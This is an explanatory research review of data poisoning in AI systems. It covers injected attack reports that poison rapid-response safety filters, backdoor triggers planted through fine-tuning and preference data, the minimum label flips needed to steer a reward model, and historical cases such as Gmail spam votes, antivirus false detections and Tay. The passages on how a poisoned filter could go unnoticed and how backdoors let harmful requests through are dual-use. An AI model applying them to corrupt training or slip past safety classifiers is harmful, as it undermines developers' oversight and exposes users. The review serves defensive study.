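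A language model wrote the questions in this test, so they were more alike than real users' questions. Huang and colleagues think this made the test stricter than ordinary use, because similar questions about rival products are harder to tell apart. With the smaller batches, the poisoned filters blocked less than 1% of ordinary WildChat queries, so the spillover was mostly limited to questions about AI products.

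The last row of the table shows how much the attack depends on the injection. Without hidden instructions, an attacker can still put the product's name in a jailbreak and hope that the filter learns to associate the name with danger. Huang and colleagues call this version "still successful", but the filter then blocks fewer than one in ten questions about the product, which is a much smaller problem than blocking nearly all of them.

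The figures for general queries are harder to reconcile. According to the paper's introduction, the filter blocked up to 88% of a broad range of harmless queries at 1% poisoning. The results section gives 39% to 50% at 5% poisoning, on four sets of ordinary queries, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% for a clean filter. More poison should block more queries, so the two figures may come from different versions of the attack. The researchers improved the attack after finding that their first version was weak at 5% poisoning and below, but they don't explain the difference between the figures.

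The 88% figure is also surprising because the honest examples should have outweighed the poisoned ones. At 1% poisoning, the training set contains 3,000 ordinary queries labelled safe and 60 similar ones labelled unsafe, a ratio of 50 to 1. At 5%, the ratio is still 10 to 1. A filter that learned these odds perfectly would block almost no ordinary queries. The lower figures are safer to rely on, and even at those figures a filter would be unusable. Reaching 5% takes about 90 poisoned reports, a tenth of all the reports in the experiment.

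A developer who followed Peng and colleagues would reset the threshold after retraining, a step that Huang and colleagues don't report taking. Resetting it would probably do little against a narrow attack, because the developer's harmless queries contain few examples of the targeted kind and the overall refusal rate hardly changes. Against a general attack, it could bring refusals back down, but the filter would miss more jailbreaks. It might also fail, because Peng and colleagues set the threshold on the same queries they had trained on. The filter has already learned to pass those queries, so its refusal rate on them could be low even while it blocked new queries from the public.

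Poisoned reports can also plant a backdoor that makes the filter miss attacks. Huang and colleagues found that up to 96% of harmful requests containing the trigger got through at 1% poisoning.

### Would the developer notice?

Suppose 0.5% of harmless requests mention a certain product, and a poisoned filter blocks 97% of those. If the filter normally blocks a share $b$ of harmless requests, the new share is

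$$b'=0.995\,b+0.005\times 0.97$$

The second term is 0.485 percentage points, so the overall rate rises by about half a point whatever it was before. That rise looks more alarming when the starting rate is low. The table below takes its starting rates from the range for clean filters in Huang and colleagues' experiments and from two refusal rates on real traffic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, 0.38% for Anthropic's earlier system and 0.05% for the newer one.

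| Filter | Normal block rate | Block rate after the attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Llama Guard 4, highest | 3.2% | 3.7% | 1.1 times |
| Clean Llama Guard 4, lowest | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.6 times |
| Anthropic's earlier system | 0.38% | 0.86% | 2.3 times |
| Anthropic's newer system | 0.05% | 0.53% | 11 times |

The same attack would be easy to miss on the first filter but obvious on the last. Making a filter more precise therefore also makes attacks easier to detect, because there is less background error to hide them. To raise a 0.05% rate by only a tenth, the attacker would have to choose a subject about a hundred times rarer than this product.

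Random variation wouldn't hide even the smallest of these increases. If a filter handles a million harmless requests a day and blocks 2% of them, that rate would vary by chance by only about 0.014 percentage points from day to day. But the developer may not suspect sabotage, because an honest repair can also increase refusals, as it did in Anthropic's test of rapid response.

Spillover makes the attack easier to notice, so an attacker who can't control it can't be sure of going undetected. If two rival products each appear in another 0.5% of requests, and the filter blocks about half of those, the total increase in blocked requests doubles to about one percentage point.

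Victims may also complain, because users notice a refusal at once, whereas they may never learn that a poisoned assistant told them something false. A company whose name triggers refusals has a strong reason to contact the developer. Anthropic writes that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 may change in response to feedback and to their behaviour in the real world, so complaints could lead to a fix. Complaints would arrive more slowly if the attack affected automated requests, since a program may only log an error.

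### From the experiment to a production filter

Huang and colleagues attacked a copy of the method that they rebuilt from published code, not a company's pipeline, and they knew how it asks the language model to write variants. Anthropic lists rapid response among its safeguards, but an outsider doesn't know what instructions its variant-writing model receives or what else goes into the training set. An attacker would have to guess, and might have little evidence of whether a report had worked until the next version of the filter appeared.

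The small training set may also have helped the attack. Anthropic trains its classifiers on synthetic examples of both harmful and harmless text about weapons. If a developer's harmless examples included thousands of questions on the targeted subject, 60 poisoned ones would have much less effect. Huang and colleagues argue that harmless data would have to outnumber the poison by orders of magnitude, which could slow the repair. They infer this from how little poison they needed, and didn't test different amounts of harmless data. For a narrow attack, the number of harmless examples on the targeted subject probably matters more than the total, but the developer doesn't know in advance which subject an attacker will target.

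All the attacks used fixed, handwritten injections. The experiments may understate the danger, because other researchers have developed automated methods that find stronger injections. Huang and colleagues found that two defences worked well against the handwritten injections. They predict that automated attacks will be able to hijack any model that writes variants, but they haven't tested this.

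Huang and colleagues drew stronger conclusions in the ICML version of their paper than in the earlier workshop version. In the workshop version, they wrote that the weakness is "not inevitable across all adaptive guard training pipelines". They dropped that sentence from the ICML version, and its impact statement describes a dilemma in which rapid-response systems can't combine fast adaptation, good generalisation and resistance to poisoned data. The experiments support the earlier wording better. They show that one design fails when its variant-writing model obeys instructions in the reports, and a design that prevented this might keep all three properties.

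Other self-updating filters could have related weaknesses. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a small filter that flags prompts unlike its training data and then retrains on them. The filter needed a median of only two updates, each on a single prompt, to reach its best performance against a new kind of attack.

Such quick learning would be a liability if people sent prompts to mislead the filter. Yang and colleagues updated the filter only with real jailbreaks, although its detector also flagged about 3% of the ordinary prompts in their test. Ordinary prompts vastly outnumber attacks in a live service, so most flagged prompts could be ordinary. If the filter treated every unfamiliar prompt as an attack, a person could teach it to block a harmless format by sending a few unusual requests, without a jailbreak or an injection. Yang and colleagues don't discuss poisoned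 prompts among the threats to their results.

Before publishing, Huang and colleagues warned the organisations they thought might be directly affected and received approval to release the work. Two of the five researchers list affiliations with Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so people at both companies knew of the problem before publication. The paper doesn't name the organisations that were warned or report whether any changed its pipeline.

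## Theory and scaling measurements: how many poisoned examples are needed

Most of the experiments on annotators and users report the poison as a share of the training data, such as 0.5% or 5% of the comparisons. Their datasets held a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of examples, far fewer than a popular chatbot collects. How practical the attacks are therefore depends on whether an attacker must control a fixed share of the data or only a fixed number of examples.

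Suppose an attacker succeeds with 100 poisoned ratings out of 10,000, and the developer's dataset then grows to 10 million ratings. If the attack needs a 1% share, the attacker must now supply 100,000 ratings, which would take 23 days without a break at 20 seconds each. If it needs a fixed count, 100 ratings are still enough, which would take about half an hour.

### A near-constant number in supervised training

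The main evidence that poisoning requires a fixed number of examples comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. As is normal in pretraining, larger models were trained on more text, so the largest were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

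The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Models of every size tested learned it from 250 poisoned documents, and none learned it from 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The outcome hardly changed even though the share fell about 22-fold, which is strong evidence that this kind of backdoor does not require a fixed share of the training text.

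Souly and colleagues found much the same in fine-tuning. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when a trigger appeared, using datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. In each case, the attack passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They also taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and fitted a formula to the results for $\beta$ poisoned examples in a dataset of $n$:

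$$\text{success rate}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

By this formula, an attacker who wants 80% success needs about 32 poisoned examples in a dataset of 10,000 and about 36 in a dataset of 10 million. The second figure is an extrapolation to a dataset 100 times the size of the largest one the researchers tested, and they warn that other equations would fit the same data.

The number of poisoned examples needed is constant only if the training settings stay the same. When Souly and colleagues lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth of its earlier value, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The number also varies with the behaviour being planted. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant hidden tool calls in a 4-billion-parameter model. The model never learned the backdoor from fewer than 750 poisoned examples but commonly did from about 1,000,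 whatever their share of the data. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a weaker test of whether that share matters.

### When clean data helps the attacker

Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 600 questions about birds, all from a user called Michael and all answered with outdated bird names. The model then sounded like someone from the 19th century in only about 8% of its replies to Michael on other subjects. Adding 20,000 bird questions from other users, answered with current names, raised that figure to 72%. The rate for other users stayed low.

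Clarke and colleagues explain this by ambiguity. In the poisoned examples, the old-fashioned style always appears together with both the task and the name, so the model has no reason to connect it with the name. The clean examples show that the same task without the name gets a modern answer. In their simplified model, the strength of the backdoor is

$$L=\frac{1}{1+c/n_p+c/(a+q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data of the same kind. The constants $a$ and $c$ reflect how strongly training resists change. With the values that Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration (50 and 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples have a strength of 3% alone and 76% with 100,000 clean examples of the same kind. With 500 poisoned examples, the strength can't exceed 25% however much clean data the developer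 adds. The formula therefore implies a minimum count, not a minimum share.

Red-team data fits this pattern well, since honest workers write the same kinds of prompts as a dishonest one, without the trigger. But unrelated instruction data didn't produce the effect in the bird experiment. In another experiment, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again once the average training batch contained less than one poisoned example.

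### What theory predicts

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analyses a classifier simple enough to solve exactly, to find how strong a trigger must be (how far it must shift the input) when a share $\pi$ of one class is poisoned. As $\pi$ falls, the required strength grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ if the classifier's internal features are fixed, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ if it adapts them to the data, as modern networks do. If the poisoned share falls 10,000-fold, a trigger against a classifier that adapts its features must therefore be 10 times as strong, instead of 100 times.

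This helps explain why tiny shares of poisoned data can work, but it doesn't predict a constant number of poisoned examples, because the trigger still has to get stronger as the share falls. In text, the closest equivalent to a strong trigger may be a very unusual word. Rare words worked far better than an ordinary question in some of Fu and colleagues' experiments.

For an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything, share does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative damage $\Delta$ roughly followed a power law in the poisoned share $\varepsilon$:

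$$\Delta\approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent $a$ varied with model size and training time. Because the exponent is positive, a fixed amount of poison does less damage as the dataset grows. Flooding a feedback channel with random votes should therefore be a poor way to attack a large developer.

### What changes with preference data

Souly and colleagues tested only supervised training, where a model imitates the text it is given. Their attacker wrote that text, so every poisoned example showed the model exactly what to do. Users and annotators can't write the answers, so under PPO their attack depends on which answers the assistant produces. Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour to learn, and the paper leaves open whether more complex behaviours need more examples.

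The experiments with annotators seem to point towards a fixed share, but they can't distinguish a fixed share from a fixed number of examples, because both kept the dataset the same size while varying the amount of poison. Rando and Tramèr needed to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or 2,100 examples, to get their backdoor through PPO. Fu and colleagues found that the effect of their attack grew exponentially with the poisoned share.

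In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, two passes at 3% poison produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, which looks like an exception. However, the 3% dataset also contained fewer distinct poisoned examples, about 1,275 instead of 2,125, so we would expect the same result if the number of distinct examples is what matters.

The fake-news experiment by Hillel and colleagues is more informative because the amount of poison stayed the same while the ordinary data grew fivefold. The attack kept about 70% of its effect. It would have kept all of its effect if only the number of poisoned examples mattered, and about 27% if the effect were proportional to their share of the data. If the trend continued to 10 million ordinary examples, 1,000 votes would still have an effect of about 7 percentage points. Two measurements are weak evidence for such a long extrapolation, but they suggest that neither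 rule holds for votes.

| Attack | Poisoned examples | Share of the data | Change in the amount of clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish, pretraining | 250 | 0.00016–0.0035% | Over 20-fold |
| Souly and colleagues, German answers, fine-tuning | 50–90 | 0.05–9% | 100-fold |
| *SilentCall*, hidden tool calls, fine-tuning | About 1,000 | 24–56% | Fourfold |
| Rando and Tramèr, jailbreak, PPO | About 2,100 | 5% | None |
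| Sanderson and colleagues, jailbreak, DPO | About 850 | 2% | None |
| Hillel and colleagues, fake news, KTO | 1,000, with a partial effect | 9–33% | Fivefold |

### Why both rules could be right

Whether the clean data contradicts the poison probably explains much of the disagreement. Clean examples rarely contradict a trigger. In their Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues increased the number of ordinary instructions and answers, but always kept the number of refusals of harmful requests equal to the number of poisoned examples. Their results therefore show that adding irrelevant data gives little protection, but are weaker evidence about the effect of adding data that contradicts the poison.

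Without a trigger, honest examples can counteract the poisoned ones. An attacker would then probably need a sizeable share of the votes on a popular subject, while a fixed number of votes might be enough on an obscure one.

An attack that needs a fixed number of poisoned examples in training can also require a fixed share of the collected data, if the developer trains on a random sample of fixed size. Suppose 100 poisoned ratings would be enough, but the developer trains on a random 100,000 of its 10 million ratings. On average, only one of the attacker's 100 ratings would be used, so the attacker would have to submit 10,000 to get about 100 into training. The same applies to PPO if the developer draws a fixed number of prompts from a growing pool.

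### The cheapest set of label flips

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) mathematically analyze the minimum number of preference labels an attacker must flip to steer a reward model to a chosen target. The attacker is an annotator who can flip labels but can't change the prompts or answers.

They assume that the reward model describes each answer by $n$ numbers, called features, and multiplies them by a set of weights $w$ to get a score. For comparison $i$, let $d_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers. The label $\theta_i$ is 1 if the annotator prefers the first answer and 0 if not. Training ends when

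$$\sum_i \sigma(w\cdot d_i)\,d_i=\sum_i\theta_i\,d_i$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability of preference. The labels affect the result only through the sum on the right. Different sets of labels with the same sum therefore produce the same reward model, and the attacker can choose the set with the fewest flips. If $\theta^O$ are the honest labels and $\theta^A$ are the labels from any attack that works, the problem is

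$$\min_\theta\sum_i|\theta_i-\theta_i^O|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i\theta_i d_i=\sum_i\theta_i^A d_i,\quad 0\le\theta_i\le1$$

This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software can solve.

A toy case with five comparisons shows how it works. The only feature is length, and the first answer is always the longer one.

| Comparison | Extra length, in hundreds of words | Honest choice | First attack | Cheapest attack |
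|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Shorter | Longer | Shorter |
| 2 | 1 | Shorter | Longer | Shorter |
| 3 | 1 | Shorter | Longer | Shorter |
| 4 | 3 | Shorter | Shorter | Longer |
| 5 | 2 | Longer | Longer | Longer |

The honest labels give a sum of 2. At a sum of 4, half the total, the reward model's scores would not depend on length, so the model trained on the honest labels scores short answers higher. The first attack flips three labels and raises the sum to 5, which makes the model score long answers higher. Flipping comparison 4 alone also gives a sum of 5 and so produces exactly the same model.

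Kusaka and colleagues also prove bounds on the cost. Let $\delta=\theta^A-\theta^O$ be the changes in the original attack, and let $P\delta$ be the part of those changes that the features can register (formally, a projection). The attacker then needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert P\delta\rVert_2^2}{\lVert P\delta\rVert_\infty}$$

flips. The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $P\delta$, and the denominator is its largest entry in absolute value. In the toy case both are 9/16, so the lower bound is one flip and no attack can be cheaper. The upper bound never exceeds the cost of the original attack, which is three flips.

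An attacker can achieve the same result with fewer flipped labels when there are many more comparisons than features, because many different sets of labels then have the same effect on the reward model. In tests on artificial data, this reduction appeared once there were about five times as many comparisons as features. On two real preference datasets, Kusaka and colleagues started with an attack that flipped 5% of the labels to make answers longer. Their method cut the number of flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of about 74,000 comparisons and by 20% to 30% on one of about 161,000. Some of the reductions on the larger dataset also weakened the attack. With one model, answers became 27% longer instead of 55%.

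These savings are modest, even for an attacker with unrealistic advantages. The method requires the whole labelled dataset and the model's features, which outsiders lack, and assumes that training finds the exact optimum. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds new comparisons to an existing dataset, which is closer to a user's position. It derives upper and lower bounds on the number of comparisons needed under RLHF and DPO.

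The toy case also shows when the poisoned share of the data matters. If the developer collects ten copies of the five honest comparisons, every sum grows tenfold and the attacker needs ten flips, so the required share stays at one in five. But suppose the model has a second feature that records extra length only when a trigger is in the prompt. Honest comparisons don't affect that feature's weight, however many the developer collects, so the attacker's comparisons alone determine it. In this idealised calculation, one poisoned comparison would be enough. Real training stops after a limited number of small steps, which may be why real backdoors need dozens or hundreds of examples.

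### Poison in several training stages

Counting poisoned examples in a single dataset can also miss attacks that span several datasets. Sanderson and colleagues call this the "single-attacker illusion". Their poisoned reward model revived a backdoor that clean training had suppressed. A developer who tests each stage separately may find nothing alarming, even though the stages are vulnerable in combination.

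Their DPO results on Qwen3 1.7B show how the two stages add up. The example counts below follow from the sizes of the two datasets.

| Poison in fine-tuning refusals | Poison in preference data | Total poisoned examples | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | About 640 | 93% |
| 0.5% | 1% | About 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | About 300 | 61% |

Sanderson and colleagues measure the attacker's budget by adding the percentages together, but 1% of the refusals is 45 examples and 1% of the preference data is about 425. The last attack, which does worse than the one above it, therefore uses a third fewer examples despite its larger total percentage. The comparison between the second and third rows is sounder, and it favours splitting the poison whether the budget is measured in percentages or examples.

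In a three-stage experiment with Llama 3 8B, clean DPO suppressed a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, and PPO with a poisoned reward model could not revive it. However, a backdoor planted during DPO survived into PPO.

For a model retrained daily, this suggests that a clean test after one round doesn't prove the poison is gone, because a later poisoned round might bring the behaviour back. It also suggests that rounds of trustworthy training between batches of public feedback could help. Sanderson and colleagues ran each kind of training only once, so neither point is certain for a model trained the same way hundreds of times.

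### Poison in every round, or only in a few

Hu and Duan (2026) study repeated training directly in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*. In their setup, a developer trains a model on a sequence of datasets, and each update fits the new data while a penalty keeps the new model close to the previous one. They ask whether the model's error still shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

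The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how often the attacker strikes, how large each attack is, and whether the attacks push in a consistent direction. Hu and Duan call an attack frequent if it hits a fixed proportion of the rounds, and infrequent if it hits a fixed number of them. They call an attack shifted if it moves the data in some direction on average, and non-shifted if its errors average out to zero.

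| Frequency | Size of each attack | Direction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee that the error shrinks |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee that the error shrinks |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | The error shrinks if the developer checks for suspicious rounds |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | The error shrinks |

Suppose a model estimates a number whose true value is 0 by averaging the estimates from $T$ rounds, and an attacker can push the estimate from one round up by 1. If the attacker does this in only three rounds, the average is wrong by $3/T$, which is 0.03 after 100 rounds and 0.003 after 1,000. If the attacker does it in every tenth round, the average stays wrong by 0.1 however long training continues. Random pushes up and down would largely cancel out. As with poisoned examples, it therefore matters whether the attacker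 controls a fixed number of rounds or a fixed share of them.

For infrequent poisoning, Hu and Duan prove an upper bound on the error that is proportional to $K^2/T$, where $K$ is the number of poisoned rounds and $T$ is the total number of rounds. If only three rounds are poisoned, the bound falls as training continues. If a tenth of the rounds are poisoned, $K^2/T$ equals $T/100$, which grows with training, so the bound gives no useful guarantee. The proof covers linear regression, while the experiments on real data used image classifiers.

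People who upvote the same falsehood every day fall into the first row of the table, because their votes all push in the same direction. The defence has no guarantee there, but it could still stop them, because Hu and Duan prove only that it must fail in some cases. They also measure a model's overall error, which a narrow false claim or a hidden backdoor might barely affect. Still, the result suggests a small, persistent campaign is more worrying than a single large one. Cursor's five-hour cycle would allow about 1,750 rounds in a year, so an attacker would have to take part in about 175 to poison a tenth of them.

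Short cycles also make each batch smaller. A hundred poisoned ratings are 0.001% of an archive of 10 million but 1% of a daily batch of 10,000. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, corrupted the images for one task in a sequence and found that accuracy also fell on earlier and later tasks. When they trained on all the tasks together, corrupting the same images did not harm the other classes. Their sequential training used no stored examples from earlier tasks, so a developer that mixes older data into each batch might see less damage.

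If the developer updates the previous day's model each day, an attack is likely to fade unless the attacker adds more poison. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success close to zero. The backdoors they added during pretraining faded more slowly. If the developer instead starts from a clean model each day and trains it on all the data collected so far, each new model would learn the poison again until someone removed it from the archive.

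## Past cases of corrupted report and feedback channels

Email has the longest record of people corrupting feedback outside the laboratory. Spam filters relied on users' clicks years before chatbots did, and spammers make money when a filter lets their messages through.

### Spammers who vote on their own mail

Gmail users can correct its spam filter with the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons. *The War Against Spam* (2007), by Google researchers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, explains that the company kept a reputation score for each source of mail, such as a web domain, and updated it partly from these clicks. Mail from a source with a very low score went straight to the spam folder. Google also used the clicks to train a model to find new filtering rules. A false "Not Spam" click could therefore raise a spammer's reputation, mislabel a training example, or both.

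Taylor and colleagues also observed that many people rarely check their spam folder, so honest users cast few votes on the mail in it. A spammer who marks that mail "Not Spam" faces little opposition from honest users, as does the attacker in the ratings experiments who picks an obscure subject.

In June 2010, Microsoft filed a lawsuit, *Microsoft v. Mizhen*, alleging that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. Scarrow (2010) described the allegations for the company in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* reported that, according to the complaint, up to 200,000 messages a day were moved out of junk folders. Spread evenly over two million accounts, that would be one message per account every ten days, which is hard to tell from an ordinary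 user's behaviour.

Microsoft also alleged that an associate of the main defendant cited the resulting statistics as proof that people wanted the mail, and that Microsoft believed the claim and unblocked the mail. These are one side's claims, though a company has little reason to invent a story in which its own staff were fooled. In this account a person lifted the block, and neither Scarrow nor MediaPost mentions a retrained model.

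Better evidence of the practice came a year later. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) analysed four months of votes at a large webmail provider. They detected 1.1 million accounts that spammers appeared to have taken over and used to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. Although the figure is an estimate, it is based on patterns in real votes rather than a litigant's word. Ramachandran and colleagues explain that such votes cause the filter to treat spam as legitimate, so a spammer's computers can keep sending it for longer.

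Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam" to skew the Gmail filter. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein classifies them as data poisoning because the spammers wanted to change what the filter learned. He doesn't give the number of accounts or votes, or say whether any attempt succeeded.

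Attackers organised on this scale could overcome one of the main obstacles to poisoning a popular chatbot's ratings, which is that no single user supplies anything close to 10% of the feedback. If honest users cast 10 million votes and 1.1 million hijacked accounts cast one each, about 10% of the votes would be false. But chatbot accounts may be harder to collect in such numbers than free email accounts were in 2011.

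Other groups have used feedback to punish harmless content. Bursztein gives the example of a group of users on the message board 4chan, who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking in the app stores. The ratings corrupted the app's ranking, but Bursztein doesn't suggest that anyone trained a model on them.

### Harmless files that antivirus software learned to block

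Antivirus companies have long shared samples of suspicious files, much as AI developers now collect attack reports. One way they do this is through VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through many companies' scanners and shares the results with those companies.

According to *On the way to better testing* (2010), by the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab, a German computer magazine tested how far antivirus companies copied each other's verdicts. The magazine created a harmless file, asked Kaspersky Lab to flag it as malicious, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners were flagging it. Kaspersky Lab then repeated the test with 20 clean files, ten of which it deliberately flagged. After ten days, up to 14 other companies were flagging those ten.

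The other ten files could have served as a control group, but Kaspersky Lab doesn't report how many of them its competitors flagged. It acknowledges that some of the detections probably came from overcautious scanners rather than copying. Detections also varied more than the figure of 14 suggests. ESET, a rival, points out in its response, *Kaspersky Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), that several companies detected only one or two of the files. But ESET did not dispute the basic problem. One of its researchers later co-wrote *Cascading false positives* with one from Kaspersky Lab, and they agreed that false detections can spread from one company to another.

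Boris Sharov, chief executive of Kaspersky Lab's main Russian competitor, Dr.Web, told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company ran a similar test without flagging the files itself. He said Dr.Web sent a testing laboratory two clean files with small modifications and openly stated that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them, and half of the products did a week later. If Sharov's account is accurate, an error can spread through the industry without a false report starting it.

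A much more serious accusation came in August 2015, when Reuters published *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015). In it, two anonymous former employees accused Kaspersky Lab of sabotaging competitors for more than ten years, most heavily between 2009 and 2013. They said its engineers would take an important file found on many PCs, insert malicious code, and upload the result anonymously to VirusTotal. Rivals' software would then flag the doctored file and, if the two versions looked enough alike, the clean original on customers' computers too.

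Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false", and Sharov also doubted that the company had deliberately attacked its rivals. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the best-documented attack, which hit Microsoft.

The attacks themselves are much better established than the culprit. Four companies told Reuters that they had received doctored or otherwise bad samples:

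| Company | What it reported | When |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Its software quarantined genuine printer code; staff later found thousands of good files that someone had altered to look bad | From March 2013 |
| AVG | Waves of bad samples, usually four a year | About 2009 to early 2013 |
| Avast | A large range of doctored network drivers, duplicated for different language versions | Not stated |
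| Kaspersky Lab | It misclassified files from Tencent, Mail.ru and the gaming platform Steam | November 2012 |

None of them identified the attacker. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's antimalware research director, told his staff not to try, because he cared more about fixing the weakness. Avast's chief operating officer suspected skilled malware writers who wanted to amuse themselves by making trouble for the industry.

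Microsoft's case shows that a poisoned report can pass a check for whether the submitted file is dangerous. Someone had put malicious code into a legitimate printer file, and Microsoft correctly judged the altered file to be malicious. Its software then quarantined the genuine file because the two looked so similar. The judge model in the experiments by Huang and colleagues has the same limitation as such a check, since a poisoned jailbreak can be a real jailbreak.

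The two attacks work differently after that. Microsoft's software compared new files with a known bad one, and Batchelder didn't describe a model retrained on the doctored files, whereas Huang and colleagues' attack works through retraining. The antivirus episode is therefore good evidence that people will send corrupted reports to make a defence block harmless things, but weaker evidence that retraining on such reports has gone wrong in practice.

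A later case may have reached training data. PromptRiskDB's *Poison Training Data* reproduces an account from MITRE, a US research organisation, that dates the case to 2020. Researchers at McAfee, another antivirus company, noticed an unusual increase in reports of one family of ransomware, malicious software that locks files and demands payment. Someone had turned one sample into many variants with a program that rewrites code, then submitted them to a virus-sharing platform within a short time.

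MITRE's Adversarial Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, identifies the platform as VirusTotal. According to its entry, most of the variants wouldn't run, yet several companies began classifying them as ransomware, and the samples poisoned the data used to train models to recognise that family. Bad samples plausibly entered a training set, since the companies had already mislabelled them. But the entry doesn't identify an affected model or measure how its behaviour changed.

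### Did Tay learn from its users?

Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot, on 23 March 2016. It suspended Tay within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Users had got Tay to post racist and otherwise abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability.

The simplest explanation for many of the tweets is that users gave Tay the command "repeat after me", which made it post whatever they typed. Repeating a phrase doesn't require learning, so if that was all Tay did, its users had not poisoned it.

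According to the entry on Microsoft's chatbot Tay in MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, Microsoft used the conversations as training data, the repeated phrases skewed that data towards abuse, and Tay later repeated abuse to innocent users unprompted. That would be poisoning, but the entry cites incident databases, an IEEE article and Microsoft's public apology, not a technical investigation.

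In Microsoft's apology, executive Peter Lee took full responsibility for not foreseeing the attack on Tay but did not explain exactly how it worked, according to PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed*. PCWorld reported only that many people believed Tay both parroted the phrases and learned them.

Unprompted abuse from Microsoft's Tay chatbot would be some evidence that users' tweets changed the model, but it could have other causes. A chatbot can learn abusive language from the text used to build it, or store users' phrases and reuse them while the underlying model stays the same. Microsoft could have tested this by giving the same prompts to the version it launched and the version it withdrew. Tay clearly parroted users, and some learning is plausible, but without such a comparison nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether the tweets changed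 the model itself.

Even if users did corrupt Tay, it is an imperfect precedent. They would have done so through what they wrote to it, not through ratings or reports. Any learning also took place during a single day of public conversation, when Tay averaged about 100 tweets a minute. A modern assistant usually goes through further training and tests before a new version reaches the public, though Cursor's five-hour cycle makes that delay much shorter.

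### No confirmed case for modern language models

No developer appears to have confirmed that anyone poisoned a modern language model through ratings, a bug bounty or attack reports. MITRE's list of training data poisoning cases, as PromptRiskDB reproduced it in May 2026, has three entries. Only two are real incidents, Tay and the ransomware variants, and the third is a research exercise.

Some incidents that people describe as poisoning used channels other than user feedback or attack reports. In *Poisoning AI Training Data*, Schneier quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely ranked him first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. That is too fast for most retraining, so the chatbots probably found the page through web search.

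*Training Data Poisoning*, by the security company Lakera, describes a case that sounds closer to a backdoor. It claims that social media chatter had poisoned a deployed model, so that including a particular Twitter handle would unlock it. It cites a post on X, which is weak evidence of how a model learned something. Social media posts are also not a feedback channel unless the developer uses reactions to the model as training signals.

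Organised groups have access to feedback channels. OpenAI has reported banning ChatGPT accounts tied to Russian and Iranian influence operations, and people who control such accounts could also rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But these groups used ChatGPT to produce material such as social media comments, and that isn't evidence that any of them rated answers to influence training.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that nobody has succeeded, partly because companies tend to handle such attacks privately. Antivirus companies discussed the doctored files at a private meeting in Berlin in October 2013, according to Kaspersky Lab. Batchelder described the printer incident to Reuters in April 2015, two years after it happened. Google disclosed more about the attacks on Gmail, but not enough for an outsider to judge whether they worked.

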